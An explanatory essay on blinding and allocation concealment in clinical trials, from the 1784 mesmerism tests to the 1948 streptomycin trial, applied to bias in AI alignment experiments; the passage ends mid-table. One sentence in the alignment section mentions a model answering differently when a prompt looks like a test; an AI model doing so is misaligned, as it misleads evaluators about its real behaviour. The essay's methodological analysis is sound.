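# Blinding and Allocation Concealment in Clinical Trials as a Precedent for AI Research

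## What blinding and allocation concealment are

Allocation concealment and blinding are two ways of keeping people involved in a clinical trial from knowing who gets which treatment. In a randomised trial, researchers divide patients by chance between a new treatment and a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy that looks the same), and compare how the two groups fare. Allocation concealment keeps whoever enrols a patient from knowing the next assignment until that patient is irrevocably in the trial. Blinding, also called masking, begins after assignment and keeps patients, carers, outcome assessors or analysts from knowing who received which treatment.

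Blinding and allocation concealment both guard against bias, which in this field means systematic error rather than prejudice. If a trial is repeated many times, random error averages out but bias remains. Adding patients doesn't remove bias either, and only makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

Researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, run experiments much like clinical trials. They change something, compare the result with a baseline and report the difference. Their results can be distorted in some of the same ways, and medical researchers have spent far longer working out where in an experiment those distortions arise.

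### One patient's way through a trial

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people with severe eczema receive either a new tablet or a placebo. After twelve weeks, a doctor examines each patient's skin and records whether the patient is doing badly. One of the 200 is a woman whose eczema is worse than most.

Before a patient arrives, someone has drawn up a random list of assignments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on how to report randomised trials, splits randomisation into three jobs: generating the list, building the mechanism that hides it, and enrolling patients. Ideally, nobody who does either of the first two jobs helps enrol patients. If the team is too small for that, the list should be locked away where even the person who generated it can't access it.

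The recruiting doctor checks that the woman is eligible, explains the trial and asks for her consent. If he knows that the next assignment is placebo, he may feel that someone this ill deserves the real drug and ask her to come back on Thursday. Or he may find a reason to decide that she doesn't quite meet the entry criteria. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes how recruiters turn away a patient who would get the "wrong" treatment, or delay her entry until the right one comes up. The groups are then no longer random, even though the assignment list still is.

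Recruiters do sometimes get round allocation concealment. Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson (2016), in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, searched for studies of how they do it and found three. In one, about half of more than 400 people at methods workshops recalled or had witnessed somebody deciphering an assignment list. In another, 4 of 25 clinicians and research nurses said they tried to predict the next assignment. Across the three studies, the reported methods included holding envelopes up to the light, judging them by weight, entering two patients at once and switching their envelopes, and finding the list in the chief investigator's office. This evidence is thin, as much of it is recollection and some is second-hand. It shows that recruiters get round concealment and how they do it, but not how often.

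The nurses and clinicians who predicted assignments did so by keeping a log of past ones. This works because many trials use blocking, which keeps the groups equal in size by randomising patients in small blocks, for example with two on the drug and two on placebo in every four. A recruiter who knows the block size and learns each patient's treatment after assignment can always work out the last assignment in a block. With blocks of two, he knows every second assignment in advance. Varying the block size at random makes prediction harder, and so does blinding, because it keeps the recruiter from learning past assignments.

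This bias can make the new drug look better or worse than it is. A doctor who wants the trial to succeed will steer mild cases towards the drug, while one who steers the sickest patients towards it out of kindness makes it look worse. Paludan-Müller and his co-authors found both motives in a survey of trial investigators, and found that only 11 of 57 methods publications mentioned that the bias can run in either direction.

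Allocation concealment is easy to arrange. The recruiter can telephone a central office, or log in to a computer, that releases the assignment only after the patient is registered. A pharmacy can supply identical numbered bottles. Sealed envelopes also work if someone supervises their use. One team lined its envelopes with aluminium foil to block bright light, put carbon paper inside and videotaped the seals. Any trial can conceal allocation, whatever the treatment, because concealment only has to last until the moment of assignment. *Allocation concealment and blinding* (Forder, Gebski and Keech, 2005) describes a case where concealment is unnecessary. If an emergency department enrols every eligible patient in order of arrival, a doctor who knows the list cannot act on it because he doesn't choose whom to enrol or when.

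The woman is now in the trial and has her bottle of tablets. Randomisation evened out the groups at the start, but it cannot stop people from treating them differently afterwards. If she knows she is on placebo, she may buy a steroid cream or drop out. If her doctor knows, he may see her more often or prescribe something extra. A placebo keeps both of them from knowing, as long as it matches the real treatment. Forder et al. describe a trial in which volunteers took vitamin C or a placebo for nine months to see whether the vitamin helped with colds. Some could tell by the taste which they had, and only those volunteers reported a benefit from the vitamin.

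A better placebo can fix a difference in taste. Side effects are harder to hide. If a drug causes nausea in most patients, they can tell that they are taking it, which researchers call functional unblinding. Sometimes blinding is impossible. Patients will know whether they had major surgery or a course of tablets, or, in an example from the CONSORT guidance, whether a nurse drew blood from their ear or their thumb.

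A doctor assesses the woman's eczema after twelve weeks. If he knows that she took the new drug, he may judge a borderline patch of skin more favourably. How much an assessor's judgement can affect the result depends on the outcome. Death from any cause is an objective outcome, because the assessor has nothing to decide. The state of someone's eczema is a subjective outcome, because it depends on judgement. Some outcomes that look objective also depend partly on judgement. Recording that a patient went home from hospital takes none, but a doctor decided to send her home, and he may have known her treatment when he did. Patients assess their own pain, so a blinded interviewer doesn't make the assessment blind if the patient knows her treatment.

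A large trial of aspirin after heart attacks shows why blinding matters. Among patients on aspirin, 23.7% had symptoms suggesting ulcers or other stomach damage. Forder and her co-authors point out that if everyone had known who was taking aspirin, they might have blamed the drug for all of these symptoms. But 14.9% of the placebo group had the same symptoms, so only the remaining 8.8 percentage points could be attributed to aspirin.

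Assessors are often the easiest people to blind. In the eczema trial, a nurse could photograph the skin and send the pictures to an outside specialist who knows nothing about the patient. The specialist stays blinded even if the patient and her doctor know what she took.

The analysis is the last stage where bias can enter. A statistician who knows which group received the drug can find reasons to prefer the results at week eight to those at week twelve, or to exclude a few patients whose results don't fit. One remedy is to label the groups X and Y until the analysis is finished. Another is a statistical analysis plan, a document that fixes the outcomes, the data rules and the tests before anyone sees results by treatment group.

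### The names of the biases, and the trouble with "double-blind"

Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, give the traditional names for these biases. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the groups at the outset, such as the one the recruiting doctor causes when he sends the woman away until Thursday. Performance bias is a systematic difference in the care the groups receive, or in anything else they are exposed to apart from the treatment under test, such as the steroid cream or the extra appointments. Detection bias is a systematic difference between the groups in how assessors determine the outcomes. Concealment guards against selection bias, blinding patients and carers against performance bias, and blinding assessors against detection bias.

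Writers use different names for these biases. Epidemiologists also use "selection bias" for recruiting people who don't represent the wider population, so some writers call bias in assigning people to groups "allocation bias" instead. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, dropped "selection bias" and "performance bias" as headings in the current edition of its handbook because readers understood them in different ways.

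People use "double-blind" to mean different things, though most believe they know what it means. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of people they took to be blinded in a double-blind trial. Twenty-five textbooks gave nine different combinations. Trial reports do not always settle the question, since 41 of 83 published trials described as double-blind did not identify a single blinded group. Lang and Stroup count eleven kinds of people whom a trial could blind, including pharmacists and manuscript writers, which makes 55 possible pairs.

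A trial described as "double-blind" can blind the patient and doctor but not the assessor, yet readers will assume that it addressed detection bias. Lang and Stroup want to abolish terms such as "double-blind" and have every report of a blinded trial include a table listing who was blinded, to what, by what method, and whether the blinding held.

### How to measure what blinding does

To find out how much an absent safeguard distorts results, researchers compare trials that had it with trials that lacked it. The usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios, or ROR. Suppose two teams ran the eczema trial, one with blinded assessors and one without, and got these (invented) results:

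| Assessors | Drug: badly / not badly | Placebo: badly / not badly | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 20 / 80 | 30 / 70 | 0.58 |
| Unblinded | 15 / 85 | 30 / 70 | 0.41 |

The odds of doing badly are the number of patients who did badly divided by the number who did not. With blinded assessors, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25, on the drug and 30/70, or about 0.43, on placebo. Dividing the drug odds by the placebo odds gives an odds ratio of 0.58. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the drug made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it helped. With unblinded assessors, the odds on the drug fall to 15/85, or about 0.18, and the odds ratio falls to 0.41.

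The ROR is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, which here is 0.41/0.58, or 0.71. An ROR below 1 means that the trial without the safeguard showed a larger benefit. Researchers would call this a 29% exaggeration, but that figure refers to the odds ratio, not to the number of patients spared. The drug appeared to spare 10 patients in every hundred in the blinded trial and 15 in the unblinded one, so the apparent benefit was 50% larger. The difference comes from five patients whom an assessor classified differently.

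One pair of trials proves very little, because a difference of five patients could be due to chance, and a team that didn't blind its assessors may have been careless in other ways too. Meta-epidemiological studies therefore compare the results of many trials according to how those trials were designed. Researchers calculate the ROR among trials of the same question, then average across questions. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, did this separately for the blinding of patients, healthcare providers and assessors, because comparing "double-blind" trials with the rest does not separate performance bias from detection bias. Estimates of the size of the effect vary a good deal between meta-epidemiological studies.

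### The same steps in an alignment experiment

Now suppose a researcher has an alignment method, which is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as intended or to detect when it does not. Hers is meant to stop a language model from flattering its users. She trains a copy of the model with the method, then gives a few hundred test prompts to both the copy and the original, which serves as the baseline. She has the answers graded for flattery and reports how much the rate fell.

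In medical terms, the researcher who builds an AI method is the drug's inventor. Typically she or her small team also recruits the patients (by choosing the prompts), gives the treatment, hires the assessor and analyses the data. The assessor may be paid raters or, very often, an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. Even then, the builder usually picks the judge and writes its instructions. Few first papers have a separate evaluator, someone who measures whether the method works and had no hand in building it.

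The steps do not map perfectly onto AI research, and enrolment fits worst. Because a prompt can go to both models, whereas a patient can go into only one group, nobody can steer the easy prompts towards the new version. Strict allocation concealment therefore adds little, much as in the emergency department that takes every patient who arrives. But the builder still decides which prompts are in the test, and she may have been looking at them for weeks while she adjusted her method. The remedy is a held-out benchmark that she can neither see nor optimise against. She may also have trained five versions and reported the best one, which is rather like choosing the patients after seeing who recovered.

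Performance bias has a close counterpart in AI research. A researcher can easily spend a month tuning her own method and an afternoon tuning the baseline, so part of the difference she reports comes from unequal effort. Unlike a patient, the model has no hopes about which group it was assigned to, but it may well answer differently when a prompt looks like a test.

Blinding is easy at the grading stage, where a short script can remove the labels from the answers and shuffle them before any grader sees them. This may not be enough, because a model trained not to flatter may write in a curt style that attentive graders learn to recognise, just as patients recognise a drug by its side effects. Rating flattery also takes judgement, as rating the severity of eczema does and recording a death does not, and some of what alignment researchers want to measure has no settled answer to grade against.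 The researcher who built the model then analyses the results, knowing which ones came from her model.

The builder can do all this in good faith, as could the doctor who wanted a very ill woman to get the real drug. But an outside reader told that flattery fell by a third can't tell how much of the drop came from the method and how much from what the builder knew while measuring it. Medicine dealt with the equivalent problem by giving the roles to different people, at some expense. Which of those separations would make an alignment result more believable?

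## The 1784 tests of mesmerism

In 1784 Louis XVI asked a group of French scientists and physicians to settle an argument about mesmerism, a fashionable and expensive cure. They blindfolded people to find out whether the treatment had any effect.

Mesmerism began with Franz Mesmer, a German physician who moved to Paris in 1778 after failing to win acceptance in Vienna and Berlin. He taught that an invisible fluid fills the universe and carries influence between the stars, the earth and living bodies. This "animal magnetism" supposedly acted on the nerves and had poles in the body, like a magnet. Mesmer claimed that a practitioner could store it, reflect it with mirrors or send it through a wall, and use it to cure nervous diseases directly and other diseases indirectly. Charles Deslon, his most prominent pupil, claimed that there was only one disease and one remedy.

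Deslon's patients sat around a lidded oak tub with iron rods sticking out of it, joined together by a cord, while someone played the piano. He and his assistants "magnetised" them by pointing fingers or iron rods at them, staring at them and pressing on their abdomens, sometimes for hours. After an hour or two somebody would usually go into convulsions, and others soon followed. Mesmer's followers called this a crisis and took it as a sign of healing. The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism watched crises that lasted more than three hours. The commissioners wrote in their *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*, published in English in 1785, that nobody who hadn't seen the convulsions could have any idea of them.

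According to The Public Domain Review's *Mesmerising Science*, Parisian physicians persuaded the king to order an inquiry because they were worried, perhaps partly about the patients they were losing. Deslon alone was rumoured to have made £100,000 from mesmerism.

The king appointed two commissions. One consisted of five physicians from the Royal Society of Medicine, the body that vetted new remedies. The other, now called the Franklin commission, began with four physicians from the Paris medical faculty, including Joseph-Ignace Guillotin. At their request, the king added five members of the Academy of Sciences, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the astronomer Jean Sylvain Bailly and Benjamin Franklin, then the American ambassador. Franklin was 78 and too ill to travel into Paris, so the commission held some of its experiments at his house in Passy. Both commissions reported that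 August, and both rejected Mesmer's theory of a magnetic fluid. The Franklin commission was the one that used blindfolds and screens.

### Why the commissioners did not count cures

Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge magnetism almost entirely by the patients it cured. They refused, because many sick people recover without treatment, and a count of cures would credit magnetism with these recoveries even if it did nothing.

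One of the commissioners' examples was a Mademoiselle G—, who had two painful lumps in her breast. A surgeon recommended a remedy called Eau du Peintre, but two other doctors told her to go out and amuse herself before trying anything. Two weeks later she had a violent coughing fit at the opera, and within hours the lumps were gone. If she had taken the Eau du Peintre, everyone would have credited it with the cure. Mesmer agreed with the commissioners on this point. When a member of the Academy suggested testing magnetism by its cures, he replied that nobody can prove that the doctor or the medicine caused a recovery.

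The commissioners thought that only an immense number of cures, perhaps collected over centuries, could overcome this difficulty. They had no comparison group. Comparing two groups of similar patients, formed by random assignment as in the streptomycin trial of 1948, would have given an answer much sooner.

The commissioners instead asked whether animal magnetism existed, which was necessary for it to be useful but not sufficient. If it existed, its immediate effects on the body should appear whether or not the patient expected them, and an experimenter could test that in an afternoon.

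### The experiments

The commissioners first tested themselves, sitting around a private tub for two and a half hours once a week and later on three consecutive days. They felt nothing they could attribute to magnetism. This proves little, since they were sceptics who knew what Deslon was doing and had agreed not to attend too closely to their own bodies. They then tested fourteen sick people, five of whom felt something. The three clearest reactions all came from poor people. The commissioners suspected that a poor patient, paid to take part in a solemn ceremony among physicians, might think he would please everyone by feeling something. The suspicion was snobbish but reasonable, and they could test it.

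A physician named Jumelin had worked out his own version of the treatment from hearsay. Of eleven people he magnetised, only one felt anything, a woman who worked for another doctor. While she could see, she felt heat wherever he pointed his hand. The commissioners then blindfolded her. When Jumelin magnetised her stomach and back, she reported heat in her head and pain in her eyes and left ear. Later they blindfolded her again, moved Jumelin away and let her think he was magnetising her, and she felt the same heat and pains. After a quarter of an hour he did start magnetising her, and her sensations faded.

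A fluid that acted where the practitioner aimed it should have produced sensations there whether or not she could see his hand, so this explanation failed. Jumelin was not a pupil of Mesmer's and ignored the poles, which could be grounds for objection, but the commissioners replied that they were testing the imagination at this point, not magnetism. They then blindfolded other people and asked them leading questions, mostly without magnetising them. One man, who knew medicine well, said his loins felt as hot as a stove before anyone had done anything to him.

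None of these people had convulsions, though, and a believer could still say that it took the fluid to produce a crisis.

Mesmer's followers held that a magnetised tree would affect anyone who stopped under it. Deslon agreed to a test if the subject was sensitive enough, so the commissioners let him choose the subject, and he brought a boy of about twelve. While the boy waited indoors, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's orchard. He insisted on staying to point his cane at the tree, so the commissioners put him as far away as they could and stood between him and the boy to block any signals.

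The boy came out blindfolded, knowing he was going to a magnetised tree but not which one. The commissioners led him to four trees other than the magnetised one, an apricot, and had him hug each for two minutes. At the first he sweated, coughed and had a slight headache. At the second and third he felt dazed and his headache grew worse, although he was moving further from the apricot tree, and at the third he said he must be getting close to the magnetised tree. At the fourth, about 24 feet from the apricot tree, he fainted and his limbs went stiff.

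Deslon explained the boy's collapse at an untreated tree by saying that all trees contain some magnetism and that his own presence had strengthened it. The commissioners answered that nobody sensitive to magnetism could then risk a walk in a garden, and that the boy had felt nothing while sitting opposite Deslon in the coach on the way there. They also saw that the collapse was more useful than no reaction would have been, because if the boy had felt nothing anywhere, Deslon could have said that the boy wasn't sensitive that day.

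On another day, Deslon brought two women to Passy whom he knew to be sensitive to magnetism, and the commissioners put them in separate rooms. They blindfolded one, Dame P—, and told her that Deslon had come in. One commissioner asked questions, one took notes and one played Deslon, but nobody magnetised her. After three minutes she began to shudder, and soon she was stamping her feet and beating her hands together so hard that two commissioners heard it through a closed door. The other woman, a seamstress named Mademoiselle B—, sat without a blindfold facing a shut door, believing that Deslon was magnetising her from behind it. By the third minute she was in a full crisis and had bitten her hand hard enough to leave marks.

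The commissioners had not touched either woman, even to take a pulse, so expectation was enough to cause the crises without touch or the practitioner's gestures. But Deslon was in the same house at the time, magnetising Franklin and some others, and in his theory the fluid went through walls, so a determined believer could have attributed the crises to him.

At Lavoisier's house, the commissioners handed Dame P— several unmagnetised china cups, and she went into a crisis at the fourth. When she then asked for a drink, they gave it to her in a cup that Deslon had magnetised. She drank calmly and said she felt much better. Later, someone held the same cup behind her head for twelve minutes while a commissioner examined her eyes, and she noticed nothing.

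The commissioners had already shown that expectation alone could produce a crisis, but believers could still argue that magnetism also worked on people who did not expect it. To test this, the commissioners took a door off its hinges and covered the opening with a double layer of paper, which Deslon had assured them the fluid could pass through. They invited Mademoiselle B— to discuss some sewing and left her only one place to sit, right against the paper. For half an hour, a physician on the other side magnetised her from a foot and a half away, following Deslon's rules, while she chatted happily and said she felt very well.

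To check whether she was simply not sensitive that day, the physician walked into her room and openly magnetised her from the same distance, this time pointing the wrong way according to the theory of poles. She felt ill within three minutes and was in a full crisis within twelve. When he announced that it was time to stop, she recovered in three minutes, although he kept making the same movements. The commissioners concluded that imagination without magnetism produces convulsions, while "the magnetism without the imagination produces nothing".

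The commissioners based this conclusion on a handful of people, and they blinded only the subjects. The commissioners who asked the questions and took the notes knew what was really happening in each test, and they hardly hid their opinion of mesmerism. Their lack of blinding matters less for a convulsion that people can hear through a door than for a slight warmth in the stomach.

### What Deslon and Mesmer replied

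In June, before the commission had reported, Deslon conceded to its members that imagination probably caused most of the effects, and he suggested that doctors should then learn to use it. This was a better argument than his one about the trees, because the experiments had shown that the fluid did not cause the crises, but not that the treatment failed to help patients. The commissioners answered that repeated convulsions were harmful, might become a habit and could even spread through a town. They had good reason to worry, having seen patients cough up blood, but this part of their verdict rested on medical opinion, not experiment.

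Mesmer had refused to deal with the commission, so his supporters could say that it had tested Deslon's magnetism and not Mesmer's. After the commission reported, Mesmer complained to the *parlement* of Paris, the city's high court. He asked for new commissioners to examine a plan for proving his discovery beyond doubt, rather than his theory or practice. The court instead ordered him to explain his methods to a panel of doctors, surgeons and pharmacists.

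The commissioners dealt in a footnote with the objection that they had tested Deslon rather than Mesmer. Deslon had been Mesmer's pupil for years, the two men had at one time pooled their patients, and Deslon's principles were the 27 propositions that Mesmer had published in 1779. Patients had the same crises at both men's houses. If Mesmer now had a larger theory, it made no difference, because the commissioners were judging effects. This answer seems right about the crises. A test of Mesmer himself would have been better, but he had prevented it.

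### Wooden rods and salt water

In the 1790s another expensive cure became popular. The American Elisha Perkins invented "tractors", a pair of metal rods that users drew across the skin to relieve pain. Hektoen International (2026) describes an institution in England that treated the poor with the tractors, and twelve surgeons in Copenhagen who endorsed them.

In *Of the Imagination, as a Cause and as a Cure*, John Haygarth, a physician in Bath, described how he and a colleague made a pair of wooden tractors and painted them to look like metal. On 7 January 1799 he and his colleagues used them on five hospital patients with chronic rheumatism, and four said that their pain was relieved. The next day they used the real tractors and got much the same result. Haygarth compared the affair to animal magnetism and mentioned Franklin's part in exposing it. His wooden tractors were an early sham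 treatment, like the imitation operations that surgeons now perform in trials.

Richard Smith, a surgeon in Bristol, repeated the experiment with lead, mahogany, slate pencil, tobacco pipes and iron nails covered in sealing wax. After about a week, a patient who had been unable to lift his hand from his knee could touch a notice board a foot above the fireplace. The bits of wood caused another patient so much pain that he asked Smith to stop. But Smith never used the real tractors, so he had nothing to compare his results with. He and his assistants also had trouble keeping up the act, and he wrote that they were "almost afraid to look each other in the face" in case they smiled.

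Haygarth's rule was to begin with the false tractors. Rheumatic pain varies from day to day, and relief on the first day may affect what a patient feels on the second, so a fixed order makes it impossible to separate the effect of the rods from the effect of the day. The orchard experiment had a more serious version of this problem. By the commissioners' account, the boy's excitement grew from tree to tree until it caused a crisis at the fourth. If the apricot tree had happened to be fourth, he would presumably have collapsed there, and the result would have seemed to support Deslon. The remedy is to randomize the order and repeat the test, which neither the commissioners nor Haygarth did. Mademoiselle B—'s half hour behind the paper is more convincing, because the order is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

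Chance did play a part in a test of homeopathy, which uses extremely diluted substances, in Nuremberg in 1835. Doctors had already begun to test homeopathy against placebos. *The early trials of homeopathy* (Ernst, 2023) describes an 1834 experiment in which nurses in St Petersburg took homeopathic charcoal or a placebo without knowing which. In Nuremberg, a homeopath named Reuter challenged a critic to swallow a salt solution that had been diluted by a factor of a hundred thirty times, far beyond the point where any salt would be left. He put the odds at ten to one that the critic would feel something extraordinary.

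His opponents invited the public to an inn, and more than 120 people came. *Die Homoöopathischen Kochsalzversuche zu Nürnberg* (1835), by Löhner, a newspaper editor hostile to homeopathy, describes the procedure. Löhner numbered 100 vials, and the organisers mixed them and put fifty on each of two tables. They filled one set with the salt dilution and the other with distilled snow water. Löhner listed which vials held which liquid, sealed the list and gave it to a committee, which added its own seals. The organisers mixed the vials again before the committee handed them out, and a second sealed list recorded who got which number. Nobody was to open either list until every report was in.

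Fifty of the 54 people who took a vial reported back. Of the eight who had noticed something unusual, five had drunk the dilution and three had drunk water. If roughly half of the fifty had drunk the dilution, Reuter's odds implied that about 23 of them would feel something.

This closely resembles a modern trial. The organisers blinded the participants and concealed the allocation, so the committee didn't know what it was giving to whom. But the historian Michael Stolberg, in the James Lind Library's *Inventing the randomized double blind trial*, points out that most of the participants seem to have opposed homeopathy, a flaw that neither precaution could fix. Anyone who wanted it to fail could report that he felt nothing without knowing what was in his vial. If people in both groups had already decided to do this, blinding couldn't reveal a difference between them.

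Most of the people who ran these tests did not believe in the treatment and wanted to show others why. Stolberg notes that many of medicine's safeguards against bias, including placebos and control groups, first appeared in disputes like these. The James Lind Library's *Early use of blind assessment in a homeopathic scientific experiment* describes a later exception, reported in 1880, in which homeopaths themselves tried to tell a vial of aconite from dummy vials. All nine physicians who sent in an answer were wrong, and a homeopathic journal published the result.

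Orthodox doctors were slower to test their own remedies in this way. The Franklin commissioners admitted that experience is always an uncertain guide to whether any medicine works, and that patients often recover naturally. But they did not propose using a blindfold or paper screen to test the medicines they prescribed themselves. Blinding did not become routine in medical trials until the twentieth century.

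## The 1948 streptomycin trial

By the 1930s, doctors who wanted a fair comparison usually assigned patients alternately to the new treatment and the old one. But a doctor who knew what the last patient got also knew what the next one would get, and could choose whom to admit accordingly.

Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who later designed the assignment scheme for the streptomycin trial, came across this problem in 1933 while reviewing a trial of a pneumonia serum for the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical research in Britain. *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials Part 1* (Matthews, 2026) reports evidence that doctors had deliberately put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers* (Chalmers, 2010) notes that the groups were also unequal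 in size, which shows that the doctors had not kept to strict alternation. Hill's report was so damning that the MRC's secretary wouldn't let even the doctors who ran the trial read it.

Hill realised that honest doctors could also bias a trial. In a passage that Matthews (2026) quotes in *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials Part 2*, he wrote that a doctor's judgement may suffer "through fear of being biased". A doctor who notices that he wants to reject a doubtful case may accept it to prove he is being fair, which also changes who is in the group.

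Hill's 1937 textbook told doctors that alternation kept out both conscious and unconscious bias, and used a pneumonia trial as an illustration. Near the end of his life, he explained that he hadn't wanted to scare doctors off with complicated ideas. Yoshioka's *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (1998) finds no sign in Hill's early articles that he doubted alternation. Hill kept his defence of it in the textbook until 1955.

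Assigning patients by date has the same weakness. *An early parallel group trial in cardiology* (Hampton, 2004) describes an American trial, reported in 1948, in which heart-attack patients got anticoagulants if they were admitted on odd dates but not on even dates. The death rate was 15% with anticoagulants and 24% without. Hampton suspects that some family doctors kept a patient at home for a day if the attack happened on an even date. A patient who survives that day has already got through some of the danger, so the delay would make the drug look better than it was. There were 432 patients in the anticoagulant group and 368 in the other. Odd dates are slightly more common, because the 1st follows the 31st, but over a year that would explain only about 15 of the 64 extra patients. Chance could account for the rest, though it would not often produce a gap that large.

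### Four groups instead of two

In October 1943 the *Sunday Express* announced patulin, a substance produced by a mould that grows on apples, as a cure for the common cold. *The 1944 patulin trial of the British Medical Research Council* (Clarke, 2004) describes the tests that followed. In a navy trial that used alternation, 55 of 95 patients recovered on patulin and only 8 of 85 on a placebo, but nobody explained why alternation had produced groups of unequal size. An army trial found no benefit. The MRC then ran a larger trial in factories and post offices from January to April 1944.

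The patulin trial's organisers disguised the alternation by rotating patients through four lettered groups, two on patulin and two on placebo. A recruiter could know which letter came next, but recruiters, medical officers, nurses and patients did not know what was in the bottle. Philip D'Arcy Hart, the trial's secretary, told Iain Chalmers sixty years later that the idea was to muddle people up, and added, "In fact we succeeded in muddling ourselves up." The organisers sometimes forgot what the letters stood for.

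The patulin trial compared 668 patients on the drug with 680 on placebo. The placebo group did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The order of the letters never changed, so a recruiter who worked out what they meant, perhaps from the taste of the solutions, would have known every assignment from then on. The scheme also depended on a convincing placebo, which the streptomycin trial did not have.

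Trials continued to assign patients without proper randomisation long after the patulin trial, although D'Arcy Hart (1999), in *A change in scientific approach*, called it probably one of the last to do so. Matthews cites a survey of trials in pregnancy and newborn care in which nearly a quarter of those from the late 1970s still used alternation or similar methods.

### Getting into the streptomycin trial

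Tuberculosis killed about 25,000 people a year in Britain in the 1940s. Streptomycin, an antibiotic that Albert Schatz isolated in the United States in 1943, worked well in guinea pigs, but the British government could buy only 50 kg of it. Yoshioka describes a black market and emergency appeals on the BBC. Most patients could hope to get the drug only through the MRC's research, so their doctors had a strong reason to try to influence who got it.

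The MRC did not use a control group for two forms of tuberculosis that were almost always fatal, because any recovery was evidence that the drug worked. Patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered without the drug, so the MRC used a control group for them. Crofton, who coordinated the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). The trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, rapidly worsening, laboratory-confirmed disease in both lungs. They also had to be unsuitable for collapse therapy, in which doctors collapsed a lung to rest it. That left bed rest as the standard treatment. Everyone in the trial got bed rest, and about half also got streptomycin.

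A consultant with a suitable patient sent the details to a central office, where a panel decided whether to accept the patient. The office opened the next numbered envelope for that patient's sex and hospital only after the panel had accepted the patient. The outside of each envelope showed only a number and the name of the hospital. The card inside was marked S for streptomycin or C for control. Hill had drawn up the order from random numbers, and neither the trial's doctors nor its coordinator, Marc Daniels, knew it.

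A doctor could ask for his patient to enter the trial, but not for the patient to receive streptomycin. Yoshioka quotes D'Arcy Hart's secretary, who advised on one such request that the office did not decide whether a patient would get the drug or be a control. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC obtained streptomycin for him outside the trial rather than interfere with the allocation envelopes.

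| Who | What they knew about the assignment |
|---|---|
| Hill | Drew up the order |
| Panel accepting patients | Nothing until it had accepted the patient |
| Hospital doctors | Learned it before the patient arrived |
| Patients on streptomycin | Knew their treatment, but not that they were in a trial |
| Control patients | Did not know that they were controls, or that there was a trial |
| Specialists reading X-rays | Nothing |
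| Bacteriologists testing sputum | Nothing |

### Open treatment and blind readers

The control patients got a hospital bed sooner than they would have otherwise, then received the usual care, usually on a different ward from the streptomycin patients. Because they didn't know about the trial, they had no reason to feel cheated or to look for streptomycin on the black market. This prevented some performance bias, but it depended on not asking the patients for consent, which would be unacceptable today.

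According to Hampton, the organisers considered placebo injections unethical. Patients received streptomycin injections daily for four months, so a placebo would have meant months of useless injections for people who were already very ill. Placebo injections might not have concealed who was receiving streptomycin anyway, because the drug can damage the inner ear and cause dizziness.

The organisers could still blind the people who judged the X-rays. Every month, three specialists graded each patient's chest films without knowing who had received streptomycin, and settled their usually slight disagreements by discussion. Blinding mattered because deciding whether a shadow on a lung has shrunk takes judgement.

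The trial included 107 patients. After six months, 4 of the 55 on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 controls. Crofton gives 15 control deaths, but the statistics in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) are only consistent with 14. Armitage puts the death rate among controls at 3.7 times the rate on streptomycin, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred trials. Patients on streptomycin also showed more improvement on their X-rays.

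The benefit then faded as the bacteria became resistant to the drug. At six months, laboratories could still grow tuberculosis bacteria from 47 of the 55 streptomycin patients. By the end of a year, 12 streptomycin patients and 24 controls had died, according to Crofton's figures. A trial of only three or four months would have missed most of this.

The doctors and nurses knew which patients were on streptomycin and may have looked after them more attentively. Extra attention is unlikely to explain the difference in deaths, because the staff had no other effective treatment to give. It could have mattered more if the main outcome had been how patients said they felt.

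The trial had concealed allocation, open treatment and blind assessment of the X-rays. Many AI experiments also have to leave the treatment open, since a researcher can hardly avoid knowing which model she is training. She can still conceal the assignments beforehand and hide the labels when the results are assessed.

### Random numbers or sealed envelopes?

Random assignment was not entirely new when the streptomycin trial used it, though people often remember the trial for its random numbers. Yoshioka describes researchers at the Mayo Clinic who were already tossing a coin to decide which patient in a matched pair would get a tuberculosis drug. Iain Chalmers argues that the trial deserves its fame because its researchers hid the assignments and explained clearly how they did so. *J Guy Scadding and the move from alternation to randomization* goes further, claiming that randomisation has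 no statistical advantage over strict alternation.

Matthews disagrees, because alternation produces similar groups only if patients arrive in no particular order, which nobody can guarantee. If a clinic has two doctors who take turns referring patients, and one of them sees much sicker people, alternation would put all of one doctor's patients in the same group even if nobody cheated. Randomisation breaks up such patterns, including ones nobody has noticed, and lets a statistician calculate how large a difference chance could produce.

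Matthews has the better statistical argument, but Chalmers is right that concealment was essential, because a doctor who reads a random list pinned to the clinic wall can still use it to decide which patients to enrol. A random list is also much easier to conceal than alternation, where a doctor can work out the next assignment from the last patient's treatment.

### How a useless drug can appear to save lives

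A hypothetical trial tests a drug that does nothing. Half the patients who arrive are severe cases, 40% of whom will die whatever they take, and half are mild cases, 10% of whom will die. If recruitment is honest, about 25% of the patients in both the treatment and control groups will die.

Suppose the recruiting doctor believes in the drug and can read the next card by holding its envelope up to a lamp. When the card is marked "drug", he finds a reason to turn away half of the severe cases. When it is marked "control", he does the same with half of the mild cases. Each time he turns a patient away, the next patient gets the same envelope. By the time he has filled both groups, he has seen 320 people and turned away 80.

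| Group | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 40 | 80 | 16 + 8 = 24 of 120 (20%) |
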